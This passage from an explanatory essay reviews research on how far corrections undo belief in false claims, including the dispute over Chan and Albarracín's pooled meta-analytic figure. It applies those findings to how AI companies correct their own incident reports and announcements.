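The exaggeration rates themselves don't apply to AI companies. A university's press release usually accompanies a paper that outside scientists have reviewed, so anyone can measure how far the release departs from it. An AI company often writes both the technical report and the announcement, and it may have customers and investors to impress. An announcement that matches an exaggerated report would count as accurate by Sumner's method.

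### How much a correction undoes

A standard psychology experiment on corrections closely resembles a hurried incident report. As *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes it, people read a series of messages about an event such as a warehouse fire. They first read that carelessly stored flammable liquids were to blame, and later that this explanation has been withdrawn. When asked what could have caused the explosions, they still tend to base their answers on the liquids. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, this can happen even when people clearly remember the correction. Some readers of Anthropic's July diagnosis, which the company later revised, may have kept relying on it in the same way.

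To measure the effect, researchers can compare three groups. Let B₀ be the average belief in a false claim among people who never saw it, B₁ the average among people who saw it, and B₂ the average among people who saw both the claim and a correction. If s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals' beliefs vary, then

correction effect = (B₁ − B₂) / s

persistence effect = (B₂ − B₀) / s

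A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined the results of 75 studies of corrections to false scientific claims. They later fixed some mistakes in their data and, in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), put the correction effect at 0.39, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.50. If beliefs follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who saw no correction believed the false claim more strongly than the average person who saw one. In an earlier response to a critic, they put the persistence effect, which is the effect of the false claim that remains after a correction, at 0.34. Corrections therefore removed roughly half of the false claim's effect. This estimate is rough because only 28% of the experiments measured both effects.

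But the meta-analysis's abstract stated that attempts to correct such claims "were, on average, not successful". That conclusion came from a pooled figure of 0.11, which was not significantly different from zero. Chan and Albarracín had given the persistence effects a minus sign and combined them with the correction effects. With equal numbers of each, the result would be zero whenever corrections removed half of the false belief. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Subtracting the five pounds not lost from the five lost would suggest that the diet had done nothing.

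Chan and Albarracín replied that by "debunking" they meant eliminating a false belief, not just weakening it. They also argued that pooling let them include more experiments and balanced opposite biases in what researchers publish. Their definition is consistent, but most readers would take "not successful" to mean that corrections don't work. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, estimated that 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín checked the same 52 papers and counted six, or about 12%, so even by their count some specialists had misunderstood the result.

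Repeating the analysis didn't solve this problem, because the problem was in what the number meant. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reran the original code on the original data and got the same main results. Peer review hadn't prevented the problem either, and the journal published the criticism more than two years after the original paper.

Other meta-analyses also find that corrections help without working completely, but they give quite different sizes for these effects. *How to unring the bell* (Walter and Murphy, 2018) measured the effect of corrections as a correlation, where 0 means no effect. The average was 0.35, but it was only 0.14 for real-world false claims and 0.48 for claims that researchers had invented. Experiments with fictional warehouse fires may therefore make corrections look more effective than they usually are.

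*A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation in the face of correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies and found that the influence left after a correction was small, about 0.05 on the same scale, where Chan and Albarracín's persistence effect would be about 0.17. It also found that corrections worked less well after a delay, or when people had heard the false claim several times or from a credible source. They worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim. A company that has misdescribed an incident is therefore well placed to correct the mistake, particularly if it does so before news outlets have repeated it for weeks.

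*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with a total of 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed people's beliefs immediately, but most of the effect faded within two weeks. Simple reminders made it last significantly longer. Companies should probably repeat an important correction whenever they mention the incident again, instead of only adding it to the original post.
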